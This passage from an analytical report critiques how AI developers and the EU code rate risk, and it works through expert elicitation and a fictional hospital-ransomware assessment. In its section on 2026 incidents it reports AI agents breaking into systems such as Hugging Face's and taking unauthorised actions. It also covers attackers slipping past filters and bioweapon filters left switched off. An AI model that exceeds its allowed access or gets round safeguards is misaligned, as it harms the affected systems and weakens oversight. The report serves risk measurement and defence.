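| Insecure computer code | Medium to high | Medium to high |
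| Stories involving child sexual abuse | Low | Very high |
| Malicious software | Low | High to very high |

Cohere doesn't multiply these ratings in its chart, so it avoids impossible scores. But a reader who wants to know which harm matters most has to combine them somehow. If the reader numbers the levels from 1 to 4 and multiplies, discrimination scores 9 and the abuse stories score 4. If the levels are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 10 instead, the scores are 9 and 10, which reverses the order. Renumbering the levels can have this effect with any ordinal ratings.

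The reasons given for the ratings are a bigger problem. Cohere rates the likelihood of discrimination as high because "there is a large body of research on this potential harm". Discrimination may well be likely, but the amount of research is the wrong kind of evidence for that, because it shows how much attention a harm has received rather than how often it happens. Researchers might study a rare harm intensively because it is severe, and neglect a common one because it is new.

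Cohere rates the abuse stories and the malicious software as low likelihood because businesses typically restrict how employees use their systems. It doesn't mention any controls in its discrimination rating. The chart may therefore show two harms rated after safeguards alongside one rated before them, which is the confusion that O'Donnell and colleagues found in FMEA. Cohere also can't easily check those restrictions, because it has no access to customers' data or systems when they run its models on their own computers.

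Still, Cohere explains its ratings, and nobody could have spotted these problems without those explanations. It also limits the ratings to business use and warns that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. That is more useful than "low" alone, although the rating covers only part of the danger if somebody steals the model or uses it in a way Cohere didn't expect.

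Cohere first concentrates on risks that are highly likely, given what language models do well and where they tend to fail, and then considers how severe the resulting harms would be. This order can exclude a rare catastrophe before anyone has rated its severity.

### A limit on severity without a limit on likelihood

The larger developers mostly don't use charts like this, but several define how bad a harm must be before their framework covers it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) sets out their definitions side by side. These were the positions in June 2026:

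| Developer | Harm it is concerned with | How likely it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its compliance framework | Includes over 50 deaths from one incident, or $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| xAI | Over 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No probability given |
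| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes | A model "could substantially contribute" |
| Google | "Severe harm", without a number | No probability given |

Anthropic's compliance framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, uses figures close to those in California's SB 53. It also has two levels for cyberattacks, which the Responsible Scaling Policy leaves out. Anthropic explains that "catastrophic risk" in the Responsible Scaling Policy means something much more extreme, such as a threat to human existence. A reader who compared the two documents and missed this difference could think Anthropic had revised its view of a risk when it had only rated the risk on a different scale.

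The same problem affects comparisons between companies. An attack that killed 500 people and cost $5 billion would exceed the severity thresholds in xAI's framework and Anthropic's compliance framework, but not OpenAI's. A statement that a model poses no risk of severe harm would therefore rule out less harm if it came from OpenAI than if it came from xAI, even if both had assessed their models perfectly.

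The frameworks also differ in how much financial damage they treat as equivalent to a death. xAI treats 100 deaths like $1 billion in damage, or $10 million per death. Anthropic's figures work out at $20 million per death. OpenAI's are too vague for an exact calculation, but reading them as 2,000 deaths and $200 billion gives $100 million. The companies surely didn't intend these as prices for a life, but the result is that a purely financial disaster has to be much larger relative to a deadly one to count under OpenAI's definition than under xAI's.

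A severity threshold can also put risks in the wrong order. A 1% chance of killing 150 people (1.5 expected deaths) is above xAI's threshold for deaths, if 1% is "non-trivial", while a 50% chance of killing 90 people (45 expected deaths) is below it. The range above the threshold also has no upper limit, like the open top band of a risk matrix.

A line like this can be a sensible way to decide which harms a framework covers. A policy on catastrophes doesn't need to cover every fatal accident, and other rules may deal with the smaller harms. The line becomes a problem when a company uses it to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because the company then needs to know how likely the harm is, and "non-trivial" might mean 10% to one assessor and one in a million to another.

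Meta uses its own filter, concentrating on outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and "net-new", meaning that nobody could currently bring them about in the way described without general-purpose AI. The last condition is meant to isolate the danger that AI adds. But it would exclude a tenfold increase in an existing type of attack caused by a model, even though AI would have added that danger too, and the extra attacks might cause far more deaths than a new type of attack that a model made barely possible.

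### What the 2025 evaluation found, and how it scored

These problems mostly apply to frameworks that rate likelihood or severity at all. A December 2025 evaluation of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria best shows how little many of them contain.

The evaluators adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. For each criterion, a company could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency, and the team published the reasons for each one. The evaluators judged only what the frameworks contained, so a company with good unpublished practices could get a low score.

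Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the other companies scored below 10%. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none had quantified how well its safeguards against misuse must work, such as by setting a maximum success rate for people trying to get around them.

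The evaluation has scoring artifacts of its own. Its ratings, such as "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%), are ordinal, but averaging them assumes that the distances between them are meaningful. The one-point gaps between Anthropic and OpenAI, and between Meta (21%) and Google (20%), shouldn't decide which framework is better. Other reviewers have put Google well ahead of Meta. The evaluators also disclosed that their organisation had helped to write the third-placed framework, which belongs to the Emirati company G42.

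But the most important findings would be the same whatever numbers were used. If no company states an acceptable probability of harm, that remains true whether "partially addressed" is worth 25% or 40%.

The evaluators acknowledged that they were checking whether a process existed, not whether it was any good. Cohere, whose framework justifies a high likelihood by the amount of research, came last overall but got the highest mark for setting priorities by likelihood and severity, because the framework describes a clear process for doing so. The evaluators also called NVIDIA's scoring sophisticated, though they noted that it didn't seem connected to any scenarios of how harm might occur. A company could therefore improve its mark by adopting a scoring formula, even one that gives a pandemic a lower score than a broken flask.

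Several companies have since replaced their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent, but it used a different test. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no published framework, each got an F.

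We can't tell from these grades whether the companies improved after December, because the graders, criteria and scales all changed. The institute's recommendations are more informative. It still wanted Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and it asked OpenAI, Google and Meta for measurable thresholds for different levels of risk.

### From a test result to a risk

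Some thresholds are already numerical but don't measure risk. xAI, for example, sets its limit for biological and chemical dangers using a set of harmless and restricted questions. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI hadn't tied its limits to particular scenarios or safeguards. Meta uses numbers more modestly, to decide from scores on simple hacking exercises whether a model needs harder tests. It treats a model that scores below the limit as "moderate or lower" risk for some kinds of cyberattack.

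Neither score gives the probability or severity of an attack. Ziosi and colleagues treat estimating likelihood or severity from test results as an open problem for the whole field.

Suppose a new model answers 60% of a set of difficult virology questions, up from 40% for the previous one. Two analysts accept these results and agree that the new model would raise any group's chance of making a weapon by the same small amount. One thinks ten groups in the world would try, and the other thinks 1,000 would, so their estimates of the number of extra attacks differ by a factor of 100. They need evidence about attackers to resolve this disagreement, because further testing of the model would not narrow it.

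The developers seldom committed to monitoring dangers outside the model, such as what attackers can do or how cheaply they can draw out the model's full capabilities. In the 2025 evaluation, ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this kind of monitoring. A framework that tracks only the test score could produce the same result year after year even as the risk changed.

These gaps also make it hard to add up the risks from different companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that the variety of methods has encouraged experimentation but obscured the overall risk and how much each developer contributes to it. It brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to begin work on standard risk tiers, but acknowledges that a complete standard would take more work.

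Common tiers would reduce some of the differences between xAI and OpenAI, since "severe" could then mean the same thing everywhere. But standardisation doesn't improve a poor scale. If every developer adopted NVIDIA's formula, their scores would be easier to compare but would still leave out the number of victims. It would be better to agree on the quantities first, such as deaths and yearly probability, and then define the tiers.

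### What the EU's code asks for

The EU has made estimates of likelihood and severity part of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety rules concern only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The experts who led the drafting expected five to 15 such companies.

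The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* separates several steps that developers often combine. A company that signs must develop scenarios of how its model could cause harm, test the model, and gather evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents and expert opinions. It must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm before deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

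AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance, because companies had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds. That seems right, because the two virology analysts would need the required scenarios and outside evidence to narrow their disagreement.

The code sets much looser requirements for the form of the estimate. A company may use a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and the estimate can be entirely qualitative. One of the code's examples is a matrix entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". The example includes no definition of "unlikely", and the readers Budescu and colleagues studied disagreed widely about what the word means even when they could look up a definition.

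Another example uses percentage ranges for likelihood and ranges of damage in euros for severity. This is better, although if each range spanned a factor of ten, a single cell would still cover a hundredfold range of expected losses. The code requires "at least state-of-the-art" estimation methods, so the EU's AI Office could argue that a company should do better than a grid of words. The company could reply that the code includes such a grid as an example.

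To decide what is acceptable, a company must define tiers for each of the main risks. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company has to define them by capability, but can choose whether to include estimates of risk. It could therefore estimate the probability of a disaster, as the code requires, and still define its tiers entirely by what the model can do. The estimate has to inform the final decision, but the code doesn't specify how much it should count.

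A company must also justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable. This is probably the most valuable requirement in this part of the code, because the 2025 evaluators couldn't find a connection between tiers and acceptable risk. A company that allows a model to reach a certain level of hacking ability, for example, would have to explain why society would still be safe enough. Its report to the AI Office must give its reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which they would no longer hold.

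If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again before proceeding.

The company must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail, and it should consider how accurate similar assessments have been. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, which is understandable because the risks vary so much. But the margin is hard to check unless the estimate is a number. If a company's limit is a 1% chance of disaster a year and its estimate is 0.2%, the margin is a factor of five. Nobody can tell how large the margin is when the limit is "possible" and the estimate is "unlikely".

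A company must judge the overall risk as well as each separate one, but it can't add up three ratings of "moderate", just as it can't add up three green cells in a matrix. If it instead estimates the yearly chance of disaster at 0.4% each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it can see that the total, about 1.2%, exceeds a 1% limit.

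## Can calibrated probabilities replace scores for AI risks?

A company can add up yearly chances of 0.4% for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it first has to estimate them. Most of the dangers in AI safety frameworks have no records like those flood insurers can use, so the estimates have to come mainly from experts' judgement.

Researchers have already produced probabilities for some AI risks, so in that sense probabilities can replace scores now. It is much less clear that these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as forecasters say they will. For example, about one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely will happen. Nobody has yet shown that estimates of severe AI risks are calibrated.

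### How to question experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously and give their reasons. They then see everyone else's answers and reasons, and can change their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the later rounds help clear up disagreements that arose only because somebody misread a definition. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

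The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of this. Experts estimate alone, discuss their answers, and then estimate alone again. The organisers combine the final answers mathematically, so the group doesn't have to agree. ICH's "Working Together, Alone" procedure for drug companies also alternates between individual and group work, but it ends with the team assessing each risk together, so a senior person's view can still prevail.

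Each expert in an IDEA study gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts this format for AI because it reduces overconfidence.

In Cooke's method, the experts also answer test questions whose answers only the organisers know, and the organisers give more weight to the experts who do well on them. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the test questions were about past changes in food prices, and the real questions were about future ones.

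Experts get one score for calibration, which means that their ranges contain the truth as often as they say they will, and another for informativeness, which means that their ranges are narrow (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*). A range of −90% to +900% for the change in the price of bread will contain the truth, but it is too wide to be useful. The two scores are multiplied to give the expert's weight. Suppose an engineer scores 0.6 for calibration and 1 for informativeness, and a consultant scores 0.1 and 2. The products are 0.6 and 0.2, so the engineer gets three-quarters of the weight. If the engineer puts a risk at 4% and the consultant puts it at 20%, the weighted estimate is 8%, compared with 12% for a simple average.

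### Does testing the experts help?

Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reviewed 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to test experts. Overall, weighting experts' judgments by their test performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally.

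The size of the advantage over equal weights is less certain. In an earlier set of 45 comparisons, Cooke's weights beat equal weights 44 times. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparisons used the same test questions that had set the weights, and the same scoring formula, which favours Cooke's method. The advantage can shrink on questions held back from the weighting, as it did in a study of invasive carp in Lake Erie, though it didn't disappear there. Williams and colleagues also cite studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding", so a small advantage may not always justify the effort of running it.

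Choosing the test questions is also difficult for AI. An organiser could ask about last year's ransomware payments, and the answers would show whose ranges are too narrow. But someone who is good at estimating ransomware payments may be bad at judging the chance of an engineered pandemic. The AI studies described below didn't use test questions to weight their experts, so nobody knows which experts deserved more trust.

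### One step of a cyberattack

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, began with a small pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). In the pilot's scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large American company and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

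The pilot's experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that task but none harder. Their estimates were 30% to 35% for the models of the time, and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

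Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers dropped two of those for misunderstanding it. The remaining five had worked in two separate groups. These were their estimates for the fourth task:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| **Group B** | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. With five people this could easily be chance, but it should worry a company that consults a single panel. A company that heard only from Group B would have seen two experts agree on 33%.

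The groups had the same evidence and disagreed about what it meant. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than any exercise, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Identifying this disagreement is useful because researchers can investigate it. For example, they could run an uplift study, which compares how people do on a realistic task with and without the model.

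### A ransomware model from start to finish

SaferAI then built models of nine complete attacks, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe. In one of them, a moderately capable gang attacks small businesses with ransomware. The model works like this:

1. The researchers define the attacker, the target and the method. Here the gang breaks in through software exposed to the internet, steals the victim's data, encrypts it and demands money.
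2. They split the yearly damage into four factors: the number of gangs, the attempts each gang makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. They split the chance of success into stages, such as getting in and moving through the network. They take these from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The attack fails if any stage fails.
4. They estimate each factor without AI, mostly from past data, and a specialist checks the figures.
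5. Experts estimate how each factor would change if the gangs had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. There are ten factors and five tasks, which makes up to 50 sets of estimates per expert.
6. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies them. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible yearly damage. This is called a Monte Carlo simulation.

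As an invented example, suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, and each successful attack costs the victim $200,000. An attempt must pass four stages, each with a 50% chance of success, so it succeeds 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴). That gives 125 successful attacks and $25 million in damage a year. If AI raises the chance of success at each stage to 60%, the overall chance rises to about 13% (0.6⁴), and the damage roughly doubles to $52 million.

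These factors are all on ratio scales, unlike the ratings in a risk priority number, so multiplying them gives a meaningful result, an amount of money per year.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached gave estimates for the ransomware model. They agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of gangs, perhaps because a probability can't go above 100%. Some judged their own uncertainty poorly. Experts should probably give wider ranges when their answers are further from everyone else's, but the correlation between range width and distance from the other answers varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure.

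For the other eight attacks, SaferAI had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, where simulated and human experts could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large.

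The models estimated that the AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk from seven of the nine attacks. The estimated risk fell for the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. This drop was partly a scoring artifact, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average even when the best guess hadn't fallen.

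The formula that SaferAI used for quantities shows how this can happen. It takes the average to be (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. If the original best guess is 2, with a range of 1 to 21, the average is 5. If a simulated expert gives a higher best guess of 2.5, but with a range of 1 to 4, the average halves to 2.5. So replacing scores with probabilities and quantities doesn't get rid of artifacts, although this one was easier to find because the researchers published their method.

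Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The figures are also out of date because they describe systems much weaker than GPT-6 Astra.

Simulated experts would make these studies far cheaper. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests them partly by asking about benchmark results that researchers can check. This is a sensible way to start, but a model that does well on benchmark questions might still be badly wrong about how many criminals there are. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also warn of circularity, because AI systems would be helping to estimate the risks of AI systems.

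### Setting a limit in numbers

An estimate is more useful if there is a limit to compare it with. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give an example of such a limit: a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage.

For now, Koessler and colleagues would use such a limit mainly to set capability thresholds, though a company could also compare each new model's estimated risk directly with the limit. In either case, they want companies to consider the limit when making decisions, but not to treat it as a strict rule. Suppose the limit is 1% and the best estimate is 0.8%, but the experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 6%. A strict rule would allow the company to release the model, whereas a board with discretion could also consider that range and hold the model back.

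They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits, because setting them requires weighing the possible harm against the benefits of the technology and the cost of safeguards. A more accurate estimate of the risk wouldn't settle how to weigh these.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter system. A developer starts with a risk tolerance, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then sets thresholds for two kinds of indicator. Key risk indicators measure how dangerous the model is, for example by its score on hacking tasks, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches a risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the matching control threshold, or the developer must pause development.

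Any two of these determine the third. Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance of a certain attack per year, and the risk falls in proportion to the share of attempts that the safeguards stop:

| Estimated yearly chance without safeguards | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 40% | 97.5% |

Under this system, OpenAI would have had to say what refusal rate was too low for Astra, which would be a big improvement.

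The table also shows how much disagreement between experts matters. If one expert says 2% and another says 40%, the safeguards could let through up to half of all attempts by the first estimate but only one in 40 by the second. A strict rule based on the average of the two would have much the same weakness as a cut-off on a risk priority number, because replacing one expert could change the decision. Koessler and colleagues' looser approach suits the current evidence better, but a company can use it to treat an inconvenient estimate as just one consideration among many.

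### How much do experts disagree?

The 272 experts in the Delphi study estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be by late 2030, dividing 100 percentage points between five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

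The 95% confidence interval for the first of those figures, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the spread of opinion. Its narrowness therefore doesn't show that the experts agreed, and Saeri and colleagues report that they differed sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe.

The averages may also be too high. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and they rated the risks in their own fields, which they may worry about more than most people do. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of that gap exists because one tournament's definition required around 800 million deaths. But other research has found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

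The disagreement is at least as wide for human extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so the method of combining answers determines whether the group's estimate is above or below 10%.

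Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. The middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters and the like, so the models were probably repeating an average of what people have written, and their narrow range isn't evidence of information the researchers lack. A company that replaced its human panel with language models might get a much narrower range without being any less uncertain.

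### Can the incidents of 2026 supply the missing record?

Wide disagreement would matter less if estimates could eventually be checked against events, as they can in most industries. There are no AI-caused catastrophes to check against, and a few years without one are weak evidence of how large the risk is. Three such years in a row would happen 97% of the time if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1%, and 73% of the time if it were 10%.

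OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. These incidents are much better evidence than a brainstorm, and they can show that a risk estimate is far too low. For example, if a risk model had put the yearly chance of such a break-in at one in a million, the Hugging Face incident would be a strong reason to reject the model.

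Estimating a rate from disclosed incidents is much harder. Suppose a developer discloses ten unauthorised actions in a year, during which its agents carried out a million tasks. If its monitoring catches half of all such actions, there were about 20, or one in 50,000 tasks. If it catches one in twenty, there were about 200, or one in 5,000. To choose between these rates, an outsider would need to know what share of unauthorised actions the monitoring catches, how many tasks the agents carried out, and whether the developer disclosed everything it found.

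Better monitoring also makes a company's record look worse, just as reported defects in Irish medicines rose partly because companies became more willing to report them. Comparing two AI developers by the number of incidents they disclose could therefore reward the one that monitors less carefully.

Misuse by outsiders is even harder to count. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI played a part, and that it is often hard to tell how much AI contributed to an attack. Some people at their workshop wanted a neutral body to collect incident reports, as NASA does for aviation, because companies hesitate to share failures with a regulator. This would help with incidents that companies know about but don't disclose, though not with those they never detect.

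Even a complete record would cover only the early steps toward a catastrophe. It could show how often agents break into systems, but assessors would still have to judge how often a break-in would lead to a disaster. Records of break-ins are also of almost no use for estimating the risk of pandemics.

### Attackers who change their methods

Criminals look for ways around a filter and share what works, which isn't a problem for a camera that checks vials for loose stoppers. A filter that stopped 95% of attempts in last month's tests might stop far fewer once somebody publishes a trick for getting around it.

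This also undermines calculations that treat safeguards as independent. Two filters that each stop 90% of attempts would together let through 1% if their failures were unrelated, but up to 10% if the same trick beats both. Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models assume independence, and that modelling the connections quickly becomes demanding as factors are added. Five factors have ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors have 45.

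SaferAI's models describe attackers and defenders at a single point in time. They assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's abilities, and leave out any improvements that defenders make in response. They also compare the risk with and without AI, which fails for a completely new kind of attack. If no amateur hacker has ever attacked a uranium plant, the starting figure is zero and any multiple of it is also zero, so the experts would have to invent a figure.

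One response is to update the estimates whenever a much better AI model or a new method of attack appears. This is better than annual updates, but workshop participants doubted that risk modelers have the resources to keep up.

### Scores contain the same guesses

The remaining objection is that probabilities can suggest false precision. A figure like 21.5% looks like a measurement, and a manager may trust it more than the word "likely". Adding detail to the risk model can make the problem worse. If a model multiplies the chances of success at ten stages and experts overestimate each by a tenth, the result will be about 2.6 times too high (1.1¹⁰), even though the model looks more thorough than one with three stages.

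The reply is that scores depend on the same guesses as probabilities but hide them. For example, the radiotherapy staff in Detroit disagreed about one error far more than their risk priority numbers suggested.

The Delphi study contains a milder case. Dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers had the same average severity score, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. The severity scores alone would make the two risks look equally bad.

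This reply shows convincingly that probabilities are better than scores. Probabilities are no less uncertain, but they let people see the uncertainty, argue about a particular number, and sometimes test it. People may trust them too much, though publishing the range along with the best guess reduces that danger. Even so, probabilities may still not be good enough for a particular decision.

Whether calibrated probabilities can replace scores depends on what the company needs to know. Suppose two risk models give estimates of the damage from cyberattacks that differ tenfold, but in both, monitoring users would prevent more damage than adding another filter. The company can reasonably start with monitoring. But if one risk model gives 0.3% and the other gives 3%, the company can't tell whether a new AI model meets a 1% limit.

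## What would a less subjective assessment of an AI model look like?

When experts' estimates of a risk differ tenfold, a developer still has to decide whether to release its model. It can't make the experts agree, but it can make sure that they answer the same question and that the method of calculation is chosen before anyone sees their answers. The fictional case below, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how this might work. It roughly follows the outline that ICH gives drug companies, but uses probabilities instead of scores.

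A developer has a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Some of the developer's staff worry that criminals could use it to disable a hospital network and demand a ransom.

### The question and the hazards

Instead of asking whether the model is "dangerous for cybersecurity", the team writes a narrower question:

> In the year after release, how likely is it that criminals using this model will lock a network of at least five hospitals out of its patient records for 72 hours or more, in an attack they couldn't have carried out with the tools available today?

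This wording fixes the period, the attackers and the severity of the harm, so the assessors only have to estimate a probability. The team separately estimates that such an attack would probably kill 20 to 200 people, mostly by delaying treatment. The developer's board has already set a limit of 2% a year on the probability of this kind of attack.

The last part of the question, about today's tools, isolates the danger that the model adds. But if a company released five models that each added 1%, the total risk would rise by about 5 percentage points even though every model met the limit. Anthropic requires extra approval when a major role in a decision to go ahead is played by a related argument, that its own models add little risk because other developers' models are dangerous anyway. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the Risk Report, in addition to the two executives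 who normally do so.

Each assessor then lists hazards alone, and the team combines the lists:

- The model finds an unknown flaw in the software that hospital staff use to log in from home.
- The model runs most of an attack by itself, so a small gang can attack twenty networks instead of one.
- The model helps a gang find and destroy the backups.
- A contractor gets hold of a version of the model that has no filters.
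- An AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems while doing some other task, without any criminal being involved.

A team of software specialists might have considered only the first hazard. Anthropic (2026) argued in a September threat report that the danger is greater across a whole attack than in the discovery of flaws, because attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it had banned also found criminals using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

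The last hazard doesn't fit the question, which is about criminals, so the team should write a second question for it.

### Which safeguards count

Before anyone estimates anything, the team lists the safeguards and the evidence that each one works.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that refuses hacking requests | Outside testers got past it in 8% of attempts | Partial, for three months |
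| Identity checks on customers who want the full hacking abilities | Testers with false papers failed 19 times out of 20 | Yes |
| Monitoring of suspicious accounts | Nobody has tested how quickly it catches an attacker | None |
| Plan to warn hospitals about new attacks | Not yet in place | None |

The filter gets only partial credit because attackers can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, an attacker would have a 57% chance of getting through at least once.

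A safeguard can also do well in tests but not be running where it is needed. Anthropic has filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, so nobody noticed.

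Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But its first Risk Report, in February 2026, didn't cover these platforms, and the company has since corrected its rating of that period's risk from "very low" to "low". Finding the problem required listing every route to the model and checking that the filter was on for each, as a drug company has to check that every vial passes the camera. More tests of the filter would not have revealed the problem.

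### Five estimates and three averages

The assessors estimate alone, discuss their reasons, and then estimate alone again. These are their final answers:

| Assessor | Chance per year | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards engineer at the developer | 0.2% | The filter and identity checks will send most gangs to other tools |
| Ransomware investigator | 0.5% | Gangs are short of people they trust with the money, not of technical skill |
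| Professional forecaster | 1% | Attacks on this scale are rare, and most would happen without the model |
| Model tester | 3% | The model took over a copy of a hospital network in 6 of 20 attempts |
| Hospital security manager | 10% | Many hospitals run old software and have never practised restoring their records |

The engineer first wrote 0.05%, but raised the estimate after a colleague read the written reasons and pointed out that it relied on the untested monitoring.

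Whether the model meets the 2% limit now depends on how the developer combines the five numbers:

| Rule | Result | Under 2%? |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle estimate) | 1% | Yes |
| Geometric mean (multiply the five and take the fifth root) | About 1.25% | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean (add the five and divide by five) | 2.94% | No |

The median ignores how extreme the outer estimates are, which helps if the hospital manager has misread the question but hurts if the manager knows something the others don't. The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by multiples. The arithmetic mean is right if the developer gives each assessor a one-in-five chance of being the correct one, because the overall probability is then the average of the five estimates.

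The rules also differ in how easily one person can sway the result. An assessor who wants the model to fail can raise the arithmetic mean by writing a very high number, while one who wants it to pass can lower the geometric mean by writing a very low one. If the engineer changed 0.2% to 0.001%, the geometric mean would fall from 1.25% to about 0.43%, but the arithmetic mean would fall only from 2.94% to 2.90%. Since a developer usually has more to gain from a pass, the arithmetic mean seems safer for severe harms.

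The developer has to choose a rule for combining the estimates before it sees them. Otherwise it can pick a defensible formula that gives the answer it wants, and readers couldn't tell. It should also publish the spread of the estimates, because neither "1%" nor "2.94%" shows that the assessors' answers ran from 0.2% to 10%.

### The same estimates in a matrix

Suppose the team had used a risk matrix with likelihood bands of under 2%, 2% to 20%, and over 20%. An attack that kills 20 to 200 people falls in the column for 10 to 999 deaths, where the lowest band is green and the next is amber. The first three assessors would have chosen green and the other two amber.

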